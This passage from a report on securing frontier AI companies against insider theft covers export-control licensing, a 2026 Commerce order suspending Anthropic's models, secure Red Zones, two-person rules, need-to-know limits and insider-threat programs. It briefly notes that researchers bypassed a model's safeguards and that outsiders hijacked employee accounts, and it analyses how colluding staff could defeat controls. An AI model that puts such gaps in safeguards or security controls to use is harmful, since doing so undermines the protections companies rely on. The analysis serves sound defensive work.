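Defense contractors, chip makers and universities manage this risk with a technology control plan, which sets out written procedures for who may access controlled technology and under what conditions. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) looks for six elements in a plan: management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation.

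An AI company could tie access under such a plan to the graduated checks that Just Security proposes. When reviewing the foreign contacts of people who query unreleased models, the company would look for regular travel to a country of concern, continuing contact with that country's agents or nationals, business or financial ties there, and other conduct that suggests a risk of diversion.

The company would also have to record what employees ask the model and what it answers. In other industries, a log of who opened which file shows who reached controlled information, but a model can produce that information without anyone opening a file. These records would deter misuse, help the company detect violations and provide the facts needed for a voluntary disclosure to the government. However, they would also collect researchers' questions and results in one place, making the log a target for theft.

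Some jobs will still require a license, depending on the employee's nationality. The EAR contain exceptions for nationals of partner countries, but no comparable exception for Chinese nationals. Each application covers one person and includes a passport, a visa, a control plan and a résumé that explains any gaps and lists research and military service. BIS considers the person's history, and its policy is to approve the application if it sees no unacceptable risk of diversion and the company accepts the conditions, such as an annual report on the person's job and immigration status. The company must keep the employee away from the controlled work until BIS approves the application.

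### Stricter rules for weapons technology

The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) cover defense articles and related technical data. They set a policy of denial for Chinese nationals, so a company that applies for a license should expect a refusal even if the employee has a clean record.

A company cannot always know beforehand whether a model's answer will fall under the EAR or the ITAR. Just Security concludes that companies may have to exclude some employees from work designed to elicit weapons-related answers, such as certain tests of a model's chemical or nuclear knowledge, but not from the models in general. According to JD Supra's *ITAR & AI-Enabled Defense Technologies*, a training dataset that encodes a weapon's targeting parameters may also count as technical data under the ITAR.

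But the ITAR also contain the best-known alternative to screening people by nationality. Section 126.18, the source of the contacts test described above, states that nationality alone does not bar access. The section applies to foreign companies that employ people from third countries, so a US AI company can borrow the test but cannot use the section to avoid the policy of denial.

### The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic

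In June 2026 the government briefly applied export controls to AI models and to every foreign national who used them. Anthropic had released two versions of one model on June 9. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government then learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software vulnerabilities.

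At 1:15 p.m. on Friday, June 12, officials called Anthropic and gave it 90 minutes to take the models down, according to people briefed on the talks (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). At 5:21 p.m., the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. In it, he forbade Anthropic to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world without a license and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Bloomberg (2026), which saw a copy.

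The order covered deemed exports, so it also applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Deemed-export rules ordinarily depend on the person's country, but this order treated British and Chinese engineers alike. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. It announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it was disabling both models for all customers.

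The published accounts mention no suspicion of any Anthropic employee. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that Lutnick feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use Anthropic's models. The administration said Anthropic had not responded seriously to warnings. Anthropic said weaker models could find the same flaws.

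Lawyers doubted that Lutnick had the authority. The department often sends companies private letters that require a license for particular dealings, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* called this one unprecedented in breadth. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cited three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that industry had relied on to conclude that remote use of cloud software is not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

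On June 26 Lutnick partly reversed the license requirement. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) quotes his second letter, which exempted more than 100 approved US institutions, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos 5. The letter did not mention Fable 5, so for four days Anthropic's foreign staff formally still needed a license to use Fable 5 but not Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards.

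Lutnick withdrew all the controls on June 30, including those on deemed exports, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day. According to 9to5Mac, Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity. None of the reported conditions concerned how Anthropic vets foreign staff. The order had excluded those staff because Lutnick defined the risk by nationality, and the government lifted it after Anthropic changed the model's safeguards.

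### Rules since June

The withdrawal applied to two models from one company and left other developers without a rule to follow. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right in the June 26 letter to change the license requirements if circumstances changed. Just Security, citing The Information, adds that officials had earlier suggested barring foreign employees of US AI companies from the most advanced models. A June executive order omitted the idea after the industry objected.

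Later measures have dealt with customers and chips. In July the administration was deciding which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026). The November rule that rescinded the control on weights also requires licenses for advanced chips going to data centers that provide large amounts of remote computing to Chinese companies. This requirement depends on where a customer or its parent company is headquartered, not on the citizenship of an AI developer's staff. No further letter about developers' foreign staff seems to have become public by early December 2026.

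### The case for excluding some nationalities

Supporters of exclusion can point out that a foreign state may be able to pressure an honest person. An employee whose parents live in China could have no suspicious contacts today and receive a threat next year. A contacts test would not detect this risk before the threat came. Passports are also easier to check than relationships, especially for a private employer. AI Frontiers warns that background checks might be impossible to complete for many of the people a national AI project would want to hire.

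Government practice offers some support for excluding foreign nationals. Security clearances generally require US citizenship, so if federal adjudicators vetted Weight Enclave staff under their usual rules, they would exclude most foreign nationals even if the company had no such policy.

A company generally cannot refuse to hire protected persons, such as refugees, because of their citizenship status unless a law, regulation or government contract requires it to. This rule comes from the immigration law that defines protected persons. Civil rights law separately prohibits discrimination by national origin.

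Excluding people by nationality is also imprecise. Suppose a company has 5,000 employees, five of whom are spies. An excluded country is home to 1,000 of them, including three of the spies. These invented numbers favor exclusion, since employees from that country are six times as likely to be spies as their colleagues. Exclusion would still remove 997 honest people from sensitive work to stop three spies, and it would miss the other two. The imperfect screen in the earlier example caught four spies and wrongly flagged 250 people.

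If a company excluded foreign nationals only from the most sensitive jobs, it would have fewer posts to fill with other people. With the same proportions, a company with 100 custodians of model weights would have to fill about 20.

### The case for judging contacts and conduct

Just Security recommends basing access decisions on an individual's contacts and conduct wherever the law allows. This approach can cover citizens and green-card holders as well as foreign nationals, and it gives honest people a way to show that they are not a risk. It also focuses attention on the relationship that a foreign intelligence service needs with an employee.

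Screening employees for foreign contacts can amount to screening by nationality if done carelessly. Almost every researcher from China has continuing contact with Chinese nationals, such as their parents, so a company that treats all such contact as a warning sign will flag nearly the whole group. Investigators need good judgment and reliable information to distinguish an ordinary family tie from an undisclosed salary or a relationship with a foreign official.

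Known cases do not clearly favor either excluding foreign nationals or vetting employees individually. Linwei Ding is a Chinese national, so an exclusion rule could have kept him away from Google's chip designs, but repeated checks of his outside interests might also have caught him. The three engineers indicted in February 2026 are Iranians, though the charges against them remain unproven.

Edward Snowden, who leaked US intelligence files in 2013, was an American with a security clearance. A nationality rule would not have stopped him, and a check for foreign contacts would probably have found little, since he gave the files to journalists. The National Security Agency responded with controls that applied to everyone. Anne Neuberger, its chief risk officer after the leaks, told AI Frontiers about extensive monitoring for unusual activity, and the agency began to require two authorized people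 to approve high-risk tasks.

During the Second World War, Klaus Fuchs, a German-born British citizen, and Theodore Hall, an American born in New York, both passed atomic bomb secrets from Los Alamos to the Soviet Union. Excluding foreign nationals from the project would have kept out Fuchs but not Hall. It would also have excluded Enrico Fermi, who was still an Italian citizen when he led the first controlled nuclear chain reaction in 1942.

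These few cases cannot show how much nationality raises the risk. They include only people who were caught, and investigators who look hardest at Chinese employees will find more Chinese spies.

### Driving researchers abroad

A researcher excluded from sensitive roles may leave, and a rival may gain more from hiring that person than from stealing a file. China already recruits through programs such as Qiming and has approached leading researchers with no ties to the country, according to Just Security. A researcher who moves there brings years of experience, and the law can punish the theft of trade secrets but not the use of general skills.

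There is little evidence on how many foreign nationals would leave under strict controls. The State of AI's *The AI Industry's Worst Fear Just Came True at Anthropic* (2026) cites warnings that such controls could push talent toward places such as Europe. It also cites a report that OpenAI's chief strategy officer told staff the company had argued to the government for hiring the best people from anywhere. OpenAI has an interest in that argument, and neither claim includes a count of departures. The June suspension lasted less than three weeks, which is too short to show what a permanent ban would do.

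The number of foreign researchers likely to leave depends on how much work the ban covers. A researcher who cannot run certain weapons tests or copy raw weights can still do most AI research, so few would have reason to leave. A ban on using the most advanced models would leave many unable to do their jobs. But the narrower limits would do little to protect training methods, which foreign researchers help invent and would still know.

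## Control of entry and movement inside the site

Vetting and export rules determine who may work with a protected model. The company must then enforce those decisions on site, so that each person can reach only the rooms, machines and documents their job requires. The draft SL5 Standard relies mostly on US government rules for physical controls.

### The government rules for secure rooms

The US government keeps its most tightly held intelligence in Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities (SCIFs), rooms or buildings that it has approved for the purpose. Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705), *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), governs them. ODNI's supporting standard, *ICS 705-1*, binds the intelligence community, including offices of other departments that the government designates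 as part of it. Builders use the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021). The Department of Defense has its own manual on physical security and visitor control.

The government has not finished applying these rules itself. According to the Security Industry Association (2026), a trade group, the Director of National Intelligence ordered in January 2025 that every SCIF in the country meet ICD 705 by the end of 2028. That deadline is more than 18 years after ICD 705 came out. Some older rooms presumably still fall short, which suggests that secure rooms are hard to rebuild once people work in them.

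Thiergart and colleagues adapt a subset of ICD 705 for AI companies. Protected models and secrets replace classified information, SenL-5 status replaces a government clearance, and the company's own security chief or site security manager approves the building. How much of ICD 705 a company needs depends on which threats it wants to guard against. Soundproof walls, for example, help protect training methods but do little to protect weights.

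### From the fence to the Red Zone

The perimeter is the first barrier to entry. A fence gives guards time to respond, though it will not stop a determined intruder. The draft calls for several layers, such as fencing, controls at the building entrance and restricted areas around the Red Zone, so that guards are more likely to notice an intruder before the intruder gets close.

The draft also adopts the government's alarm response times. Guards must respond within 15 minutes if staff lock sensitive material in approved containers when they leave, and within 5 minutes if it stays in the open. Staff cannot lock a running computer cluster in a container, so a data hall would presumably fall under the 5-minute limit. A remote site would need its own guards close to the hall, because police from the nearest town could not arrive in time.

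At the entrance, reception would check the technician's identity against a list of expected visitors and issue a badge that doesn't open doors to sensitive areas. Employees use their own badges, but anyone holding a badge can use it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore add biometric checks, such as fingerprints, for high-risk areas at the fourth of their five levels. A fingerprint is harder to lend or steal than a card, and the entry log then records who entered, not just which card was used.

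Next, the technician hands over their phone, watch and laptop. The draft bans wireless devices, cameras and microphones from Red Zones and requires all equipment inside to use cables. The obvious purpose is to stop people from photographing screens, as allegedly happened in the Google processor case. The ban also has a second purpose, because even a phone that stays in its owner's pocket could be a threat. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Portable Electronic Devices in Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* warns that such devices often contain processors that can interact electrically or optically with other systems in the room.

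A strict device ban creates practical problems. A technician may need a diagnostic laptop, which the company would have to supply and keep inside. The draft's device rule lists no exception for wireless hearing aids or insulin pumps. Read literally, it also bans security cameras, which the company could otherwise use to check whether escorts were paying attention.

The entrance to the Red Zone is a mantrap, a vestibule with two interlocking doors. The second door opens only after the first has closed and the person inside has proved their identity in more than one way. Sensors check that the person is alone. These controls stop tailgating, where an intruder follows an employee through an open door, and make a borrowed badge much less useful.

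Vestibules are slow. If each person took 30 seconds, 300 researchers arriving at an office with one vestibule would need two and a half hours to get in. A company would need several vestibules or staggered shifts, and it would have to avoid propping the doors open.

Beyond the vestibule, the walls, floor and ceiling of the Red Zone form an unbroken enclosure that muffles speech and blocks radio signals. Separate power equipment prevents outsiders from learning about the computing inside by measuring the electricity supply. Windows are allowed only where safety codes require them. The technician can now reach the switch, but someone with SenL-5 status must stay with them the whole time and log what they do.

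### From the vestibule to the weights

A weight custodian takes the same route and gives up the same devices. Custodians have SenL-5 status, so they need no escort, but they may not be in the Red Zone alone. They still need access to the Weight Enclave, which is part of the network, not just another room.

The enclave's machines sit in shielded racks that cut escaping radio signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power. The draft prohibits interactive coding inside the enclave, so the custodian cannot type and run new code there. The machines run only software that the company has already tested and cryptographically signed. These rules stop an insider from writing a small copying program on the spot, but not from misusing an approved program. A second person must approve any operation on the weights before the system carries it out.

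The last barrier is the cap on outgoing data. Thiergart and colleagues note that it works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that legitimately leave the enclave. The cap also leaves a gap, since companies sometimes need to move weights between sites. Each enclave must occupy a single facility, and any transfer too large for the cap has to travel on encrypted physical media, which a person can carry.

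Physical searches and the two-person rule have to cover this gap. At their highest level, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would let data move between isolated areas only on approved media, with two people present and the contents checked before and after. From the fourth level up, they would also search people as they leave, with bag checks and walk-through detectors. These searches can find a drive or a printout, but they can't detect an idea that someone has memorized.

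### What an escort can and cannot prevent

Escorts let a site use people it has not fully vetted, such as a visiting technician. An escort can keep the technician away from other racks, stop them from reading screens and call for help. Judging the technician's work is harder. A guard with SenL-5 status might watch the technician install a tampered switch and see nothing wrong, because it looks the same as a good one. The escort needs enough technical knowledge to recognize an unnecessary step, and the company needs to have inspected the part before it arrived.

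A building's layout can reduce the number of escorts needed. The draft allows Black Zones, areas with no network path to protected information, in the same building as Red Zones. If the company puts pumps, generators and storerooms in a Black Zone, the people who work there never have to enter the Red Zone.

### The two forms of the two-person rule

Under the draft's two-person rule, two authorized people must be present in the Red Zone at all times. Two people must also approve commands for sensitive operations on protected models or their encryption keys, and at least one must be a SenL-5 custodian if the operation involves weights.

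Requiring a second person in the room protects the hardware, because a custodian is less likely to attach a device to a server if a colleague is nearby. But the colleague may not understand the commands being typed. Requiring joint approval protects against harmful commands, wherever the person typing them is sitting, but it cannot stop anyone from pulling out a drive. A site that adopted only one of these controls would still be vulnerable to either physical tampering or harmful commands by an insider.

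The company can enforce joint approval with cryptography rather than rely on good behavior. Software splits a secret key into shares held by different people, and nobody can use the key until a minimum number of them combine their shares. If the minimum is two, one corrupt person cannot unlock the weights alone.

Two corrupt custodians can defeat a two-person rule if they work the same shift. Suppose two of the ten people who staff a Red Zone are colluding. If staff choose their own partners, the two can share every shift. If the company assigns five fixed pairs at random, they have a one-in-nine chance of being paired, and would then share every shift. If it draws a new pair at random for each of 21 eight-hour shifts a week, they will work together about once a fortnight, since they are one of 45 possible pairs.

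Two colluding staff can still be paired under rotation, but only for a few hours at a time, and the next pair may notice what they did. Rotation works better if staff learn their partner's name only shortly before the shift. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add compulsory vacations, during which someone else does the absent person's job and may discover hidden misuse. A company could also require three key shares instead of two, but it would then need three people for every urgent repair.

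Routine can weaken joint approval even when everyone is honest. An approver who has confirmed hundreds of proper requests has little reason to read the next one closely, and it is awkward to question a colleague every day. In August 2007, US Air Force crews in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed missiles onto a bomber and flew them to Louisiana. Several people had failed to make required checks, and nobody noticed the mistake for about 36 hours. An AI company can reduce this risk by requiring joint approval for only a short list of operations and by occasionally sending approvers requests they should refuse.

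Emergencies are another difficulty. Under the NIST catalogue on which the draft builds, organizations should consider the danger of requiring joint approval when safety depends on an immediate response. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would allow no exceptions to their strictest operating limits, even when systems are down. A site clearly needs an exception for a fire or an injury, but an insider could try to trigger that exception.

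### How many people this takes

The number of staff needed for a duty is:

staff = people on duty × hours covered per week / effective hours per person

A person on a 40-hour contract is available for duty about 35 hours a week on average if leave, sickness and training take up six and a half weeks a year. The table applies that figure to one Red Zone and to a supplier's crew that needs six escorts.

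| Duty | Hours of staff time per week | Staff at 35 hours each |
|---|---|---|
| Two people present day and night | 2 × 168 = 336 | 9.6, so 10 |
| Six escorts for a crew working 50 hours | 6 × 50 = 300 | 8.6, so 9 |
| Both | 636 | 18.2, so 19 |

A company with Red Zones at two sites would need about 20 people for the two-person posts alone. It could need fewer if it locked the hall outside working hours and the draft's rule applies only when someone is inside. Covering 60 hours a week would take four people per site instead of ten, but a machine that failed on Friday night might stay broken until Monday.

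The company could also have each escort watch three workers. A crew of six would then need two escorts instead of six, and the company would need about three extra staff instead of nine. But workers in a data hall spread out between rows of racks, and an escort cannot see into three rows at once. The company could instead keep six escorts and count two of them toward the two-person post. This would save 100 hours a week, but those two would have to watch the crew and each other at the same time.

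The draft's escort rule is meant to limit the danger from outsiders, but it adds to payroll and increases the number of insiders with the most physical access. All 19 escorts need SenL-5 status, so each of them can enter the Red Zone unescorted. The company can limit the added risk by giving escorts no network account and no share of any encryption key.

### Need-to-know limits

Locked doors limit where people can go, but most secrets at an AI company move through documents, code and chat. A company can apply the government's need-to-know rule to these channels, giving even fully vetted staff only the information their job requires.

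Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate this with an invented company whose training team has found a recipe that greatly reduces the computing power needed to train a model. Dr. Chen, who works on the data team, needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the mix of training data. The information she receives depends on the security level.

| Level | How Dr. Chen gets her answer | What a thief gets from her account |
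|---|---|---|
| No controls | A colleague pastes the whole recipe into a shared chat channel | The recipe |
| 1 | She opens the training team's files herself | The recipe, and every other team's files |
| 2 | Her manager asks the training team, which sends a summary | The summary and her own team's files |
| 3 | The training team sends a cleaned-up summary through a logged channel, which triggers an alert | The summary, with a record of the transfer |
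| 4 | Two people approve the transfer, and her copy carries a hidden mark | The summary, traceable to her |
| 5 | Two people hand over the summary on physical media, and she never learns who wrote it | The summary, with no network path to the other team |

The largest gain comes at the second level, where Dr. Chen stops receiving the recipe. This only requires managers to ask what a colleague has to know, with no special building or software. The later levels cost much more and mainly make it harder for a thief to get around that restriction. At the fifth level, nobody may work in two of the most sensitive compartments at once. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this particularly challenging in AI research, because researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas.

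### OpenAI's internal access

The public knows more about internal access at OpenAI than at most AI companies, though the information comes largely from unnamed people. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had tightened its controls. Wilkins summarizes the physical changes in *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems* as fingerprint checks in its offices and stronger security at its data centers. OpenAI also kept internal systems offline unless someone approved a connection, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*. Under a policy called "information tenting", employees working on the o1 model could discuss it only with colleagues who had access to the project.

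These accounts all draw on one newspaper report, which relied on several unnamed people close to the company, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025). OpenAI said it was investing heavily in security. It denied that it was responding to a specific breach, according to City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle*.

In a Reuters story that NDTV carried in November 2026, five people familiar with OpenAI said that the company kept most of its code in a single repository, and that anyone who could access the code could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work. The story quotes former staff but does not say how many of the five had worked there. The repository's size and complexity may once have deterred thieves, but AI agents can now search it quickly. The engineer accused of bugging a conference room had also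 used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives' travel, according to a court filing.

OpenAI replied that it holds much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls. It said the shared repository does not contain all its code, the critical details of its models or their weights. It also said it had restricted access to sensitive work and now regularly reviews the security of its internal tools. In August it moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure, according to one of the people.

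The two accounts can both be true, since a company can keep a few projects in tents and leave a great deal of useful code open to everyone else. The strongest evidence of a problem comes from Hacktron AI, an outside security firm, which said that in July 2026 three of its researchers broke into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees and used them to reach internal systems, including the shared repository. Because employees had wide access, anyone who took over an employee's account had it too. OpenAI thanked the researchers and said it had taken steps to reduce the risk of similar attacks.

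Chat channels pose the same problem. In 2023 a hacker took details about GPT-4 from OpenAI. The company said the hacker had reached only Slack channels open to all staff, so any employee could have read those details. In October 2026 a start-up, Cathedral Systems, claimed to have reached Anthropic channels where employees discussed sensitive model details. Anthropic said the data included business contacts and basic account records.

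### Which controls are binding

Very few of these controls are legal duties for a private AI company. ICD 705 binds the government and applies to a company only if it handles sensitive compartmented information. The Committee on National Security Systems' *Directive on the Use of Mobile Devices Within Secure Spaces* (2017) sets minimum standards for national security systems and states that others may use it as guidance.

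| Control | Binding on | Status at private AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Rooms built to ICD 705 | US intelligence agencies | Proposed in the SL5 Standard |
| Limits on phones and other mobile devices | Operators of US national security systems | Proposed |
| Two-person rule | The National Security Agency, by its own rules since the Snowden leaks | Proposed |
| Fingerprint checks at doors | No general duty | Reported at OpenAI |
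| Need-to-know limits | Holders of classified information | Reported at OpenAI, to an uncertain extent |
| Cap on data leaving a Weight Enclave | Nobody | Proposed |

A company may use some of the proposed controls without saying so. Customers and auditors would have trouble finding out, because the common security standards do not adequately cover these controls. The Foundation for American Innovation examined several standards, including the NIST catalogues and ISO/IEC 27001, and found that outside classified settings they rarely recommend sufficient protection against escaping signals. AI companies either treat a training site like an ordinary data center or improvise their own controls, with no consistent basis for assessing the result.

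As a stopgap, the Foundation recommends starting from NIST's strictest general set of controls and adding what AI sites need. Thiergart and colleagues' overlay takes much the same approach, but it will bind a company only if the company adopts it or a customer, insurer or government requires it. Nevo's proposed national program would cover facilities as well as staff.

### The cost to research

Will DePue, who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" while competition is so tense. Among the experts Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted, those from the intelligence community mostly considered shielded rooms and soundproofing essential against states, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that they were worth the money. Both sides mostly accepted that the threat was real and that strong security was expensive.

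Sella Nevo, the lead author of RAND's report on model weights, thinks critics overestimate how many people the strictest rules would affect. He told AI Frontiers that most work at AI companies does not require direct read access to the full weights of the best model, so the heaviest restrictions would fall on small groups and the whole organization would not have to move into a SCIF. The SL5 Standard partly follows this idea by letting researchers run experimental code outside the Weight Enclave without full human review, as long as it runs in a confined environment.

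But the March 2026 draft is stricter than Nevo's description. It puts every access point to the protected network inside a Red Zone, including those in city offices, and requires an escort for anyone there without SenL-5 status. If 500 researchers without that status each used the network for 40 hours a week, with one escort for every five, escorting them would take 4,000 hours a week, or about 115 people. A company would sooner give most of its researchers SenL-5 status, and the top tier would no longer be a small group of custodians. The Task Force's revised screening text of June 2026 refers to people who enter a Weight Enclave unescorted, so the Task Force may be narrowing the rule, which would fit Nevo's argument much better.

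Nobody has published a measurement of how much these controls slow research. But if 500 researchers each lost two hours of a 40-hour week to vestibules, approvals and requests for information, the company would lose the work of 25 people, more than the 19 it needs for the two-person post and the supplier's escorts. The loss could be larger if a useful idea never reached the team that needed it.

Nevo's point applies to weights but not to training methods, which many more people need for their work. A company that wants to protect both could first put the weights behind the strictest barriers and use ordinary management to limit who sees each training method, as at the second level in Dr. Chen's example. Neither measure controls what her colleagues say outside the building.

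## Rules on conduct, outside contacts and travel

When staff are away from the facility, a company has to rely on rules about what they disclose, whom else they work for and where they travel. It also needs an insider-threat program to detect when someone breaks those rules.

### What staff agree to

The draft SL5 Standard puts these rules into access agreements, which people sign before they get access and again at least once a year. Thiergart and colleagues add duties as the Sensitivity Level rises.

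| Level | Duties added at this level | What the company gains |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Nondisclosure agreement, acknowledgment of monitoring | Clearer grounds for inspecting work accounts |
| SenL-3 | Reports of foreign contacts, limits on second jobs | Early signs of recruitment or divided loyalty |
| SenL-4 | Notice of travel, acknowledgment that sensitive acts need two people | Time to brief travelers and prepare their devices |
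| SenL-5 | Special protocols for weight custodians, restrictions after leaving | Some say over what custodians do next |

The agreement is useful even though a spy can sign it and lie. An employee who promised to report income from a foreign talent program and then hid it has broken a contract, so the company can act without proving theft, even if the income was legal.

Foreign-contact rules are hard to word well. Since June 2017, US government employees and contractors with classified access or sensitive jobs have had to report foreign contacts and travel under Security Executive Agent Directive 3 (SEAD 3) (Jones, 2017, *Employees, contractors must now report all foreign travel, other activities*, Defense Logistics Agency). They must report continuing ties of affection or obligation with foreign nationals, and any contact that involves exchanging personal information (*New Reporting Requirements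 for Foreign Travel and Foreign Contacts by Government Contractors*, Mondaq). At an AI company with many foreign researchers, almost everyone would have to report colleagues. The company would need to exempt colleagues and ask about family only once. It could then concentrate on foreign officials, outside pay and unusual requests for information.

Besides contacts, cleared contractors must report dealings with the media, criminal activity, money problems, treatment for alcohol or drugs, and the behavior of other cleared staff, according to a training document from FISWG. A duty to report colleagues may uncover warning signs that don't appear in computer logs, but it may also discourage people from confiding in each other or seeking help.

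### How an insider-threat program works

US organizations that handle classified information must run an insider-threat program. Other companies may set up a similar program, and the draft SL5 Standard would require one.

The program begins by combining records that different departments normally keep separate. ODNI's *Insider Threat Overlays* (2018), guidance for national security systems, lists foreign contacts and travel, financial disclosures, personnel security files, polygraph reports and building entry records. A private company would have no polygraph reports, but it has door logs, account activity and personnel files. Combining them can expose contradictions that no single record shows, such as a badge opening an office door in California on a day when its owner logs in from another continent.

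A review may begin, for example, when software detects someone copying far more files than usual or when a manager reports a bitter dispute. The NIST catalogue behind the draft says there is compelling evidence that ongoing disgruntlement and conflicts with colleagues often precede some insider crimes. It therefore treats personnel records as especially important, but warns that using them raises serious privacy concerns.

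Even a careful system regularly produces false alarms. If each of 5,000 employees set one off every 1,000 working days, the company would get five a day, or about 1,250 in a year of 250 working days. At two hours each, checking them would take 2,500 hours, more than a full-time analyst works in a year.

Analysts gather the facts, but neither they nor the employee's manager, who may want to protect a project, should make the decision. Government programs have a designated senior official in charge. Thiergart and colleagues propose that the company's program coordinate its specialists in information security, personnel security, law, human resources and physical security. Under the rules of DSS, the US defense agency that became DCSA in 2019, program staff must promptly receive the information they need to resolve a case and must protect it. Seeing the whole file also makes it easier for staff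 to clear an innocent person.

If the risk looks serious, the company suspends access. The draft relies on a NIST control under which an organization disables a high-risk person's accounts within its own time limit. At a restricted facility, the company would also have to cancel the person's badge, replace their share of any encryption key and collect their devices. Doing only some of this could leave a suspicious and possibly angry person with a way in. The company also needs someone independent to review suspensions, since a manager could use one against an employee who had raised safety concerns.

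Timing is the hardest part, because immediate suspension protects the models but alerts the suspect, while waiting may produce evidence but allow further theft. Twitter's experience in 2015 shows the danger of alerting a suspect. According to prosecutors' account in Courthouse News' *Man Accused of Helping Saudi Arabia Spy on Twitter Critics*, managers confronted Ali Alzabarah, an employee who had allegedly looked at the private data of more than 6,000 users, and put him on leave. This ended his access, but he then fled to Saudi Arabia, beyond the reach of US courts, leaving no realistic chance of questioning him.

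### The Energy Department's Human Reliability Program

The US Department of Energy goes further for people in positions with unescorted access to nuclear weapons and certain nuclear materials. Its Human Reliability Program must ensure that they meet the highest standards of reliability and of physical and mental suitability, according to *Human Reliability Program* (2018), a revision of the program's federal rules (10 CFR Part 712).

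A candidate first needs a Q clearance, the department's own clearance for its most sensitive nuclear information. The regulation, as printed in the eCFR, then requires the following, initially and every year:

- a review by the person's supervisor
- a medical assessment, which includes a psychological evaluation
- an evaluation by a program manager
- a review by the department's personnel security staff

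People in the program take random drug and alcohol tests at least once every 12 months and must not have used a hallucinogen in the preceding five years. Some positions also require a counterintelligence evaluation.

The manager bases the yearly evaluation on the supervisor's review, the medical assessment and the test results, according to FindLaw, so one person sees both a poor work record and any medical problem that might explain it. Between reviews, staff must immediately report any physical or mental condition that requires medication or treatment, according to FindLaw's *§ 10.712.14 Medical assessment*, which gives the text as of January 2025. The department amended Part 712 in early July 2026, so some details may have changed.

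A supervisor who doubts that someone is reliable can remove them from these duties at once. An older text reprinted by Chan Robles then requires the program's management official to order a temporary removal while others evaluate the case. Security concerns go to the department's security office. Removal alone is not a reason to cut the person's pay or benefits, which makes it easier for supervisors to act on doubts and for employees to admit problems.

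An AI company could copy only part of this.

| Part of the program | Could a private AI company in California use it? |
|---|---|
| Yearly supervisor review | Yes |
| Medical and psychological assessment | Only if the job makes it necessary, under federal disability law |
| Random drug tests | Difficult outside safety-sensitive jobs, because of the state's constitutional right to privacy |
| Review by government security staff | Only with help from a federal agency |
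| Temporary removal on full pay | Yes |

Drug tests also make more sense at a weapons plant, where an intoxicated worker could cause a catastrophe within minutes, than at an AI facility, where a custodian of model weights is more likely to do harm deliberately and sober. The supervisor's review and paid removal from duty suit AI work better because both address a change in someone's behavior without requiring proof of wrongdoing first.

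### Whether these programs catch or deter anyone

Public evidence mostly concerns whether agencies carried out the rules, not whether the rules stopped anybody. The Energy Department did poorly even at carrying them out. It set up an insider-threat program in 2014, separate from the Human Reliability Program, but more than eight years later it had still not put all the required measures in place, according to GAO's *DOE Should Take Actions to Fully Implement Insider Threat Program* (2023). MeriTalk's *DoE Needs to Fully Implement Insider Threat Program* reports that seven were missing even after independent reviewers had made nearly 50 findings and recommendations.

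One cause was a split in responsibility. MeriTalk reports that the senior official in charge worked in the security office, while the counterintelligence office controlled incident analysis and response. The department had also never worked out how many people and how much money the program needed. By March 2026 it had only partly met GAO's first recommendation, which was to track its actions on earlier recommendations. A private company might move faster, but it could easily make the same mistake by dividing a case between its cybersecurity and personnel departments.

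The Human Reliability Program is harder for outsiders to judge. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Implementation and Administration of the Human Reliability Program* (2024), an audit of the Savannah River nuclear site in South Carolina, is closed to the public because it contains sensitive nuclear information. Its published recommendation is to look for gaps in an access-control system, which suggests that auditors worried about whether the system enforced the program's decisions.

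The anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001 offer some support for continuing medical review. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an Army microbiologist, had sent them, though he died in 2008 before any trial. A panel of behavioral experts examined his psychiatric records and found in 2011 that his history should have prevented him from getting a clearance. Reviewers who had read those records might have removed him from work with anthrax. But one case chosen in hindsight cannot show how many harmless people with similar histories the same rule would exclude.

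Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University who collected insider cases found that many people who stole intellectual property took some of it within about a month of leaving. This is a good reason to watch departing staff closely. However, the cases include only thieves who were caught, and the most careful ones may steal more slowly.

No public study seems to measure how many insiders these programs detect or deter. Regular checks probably discourage opportunists, and logs help investigators afterwards, but neither effect shows that a program can reliably find a trained spy.

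### Linwei Ding at Google

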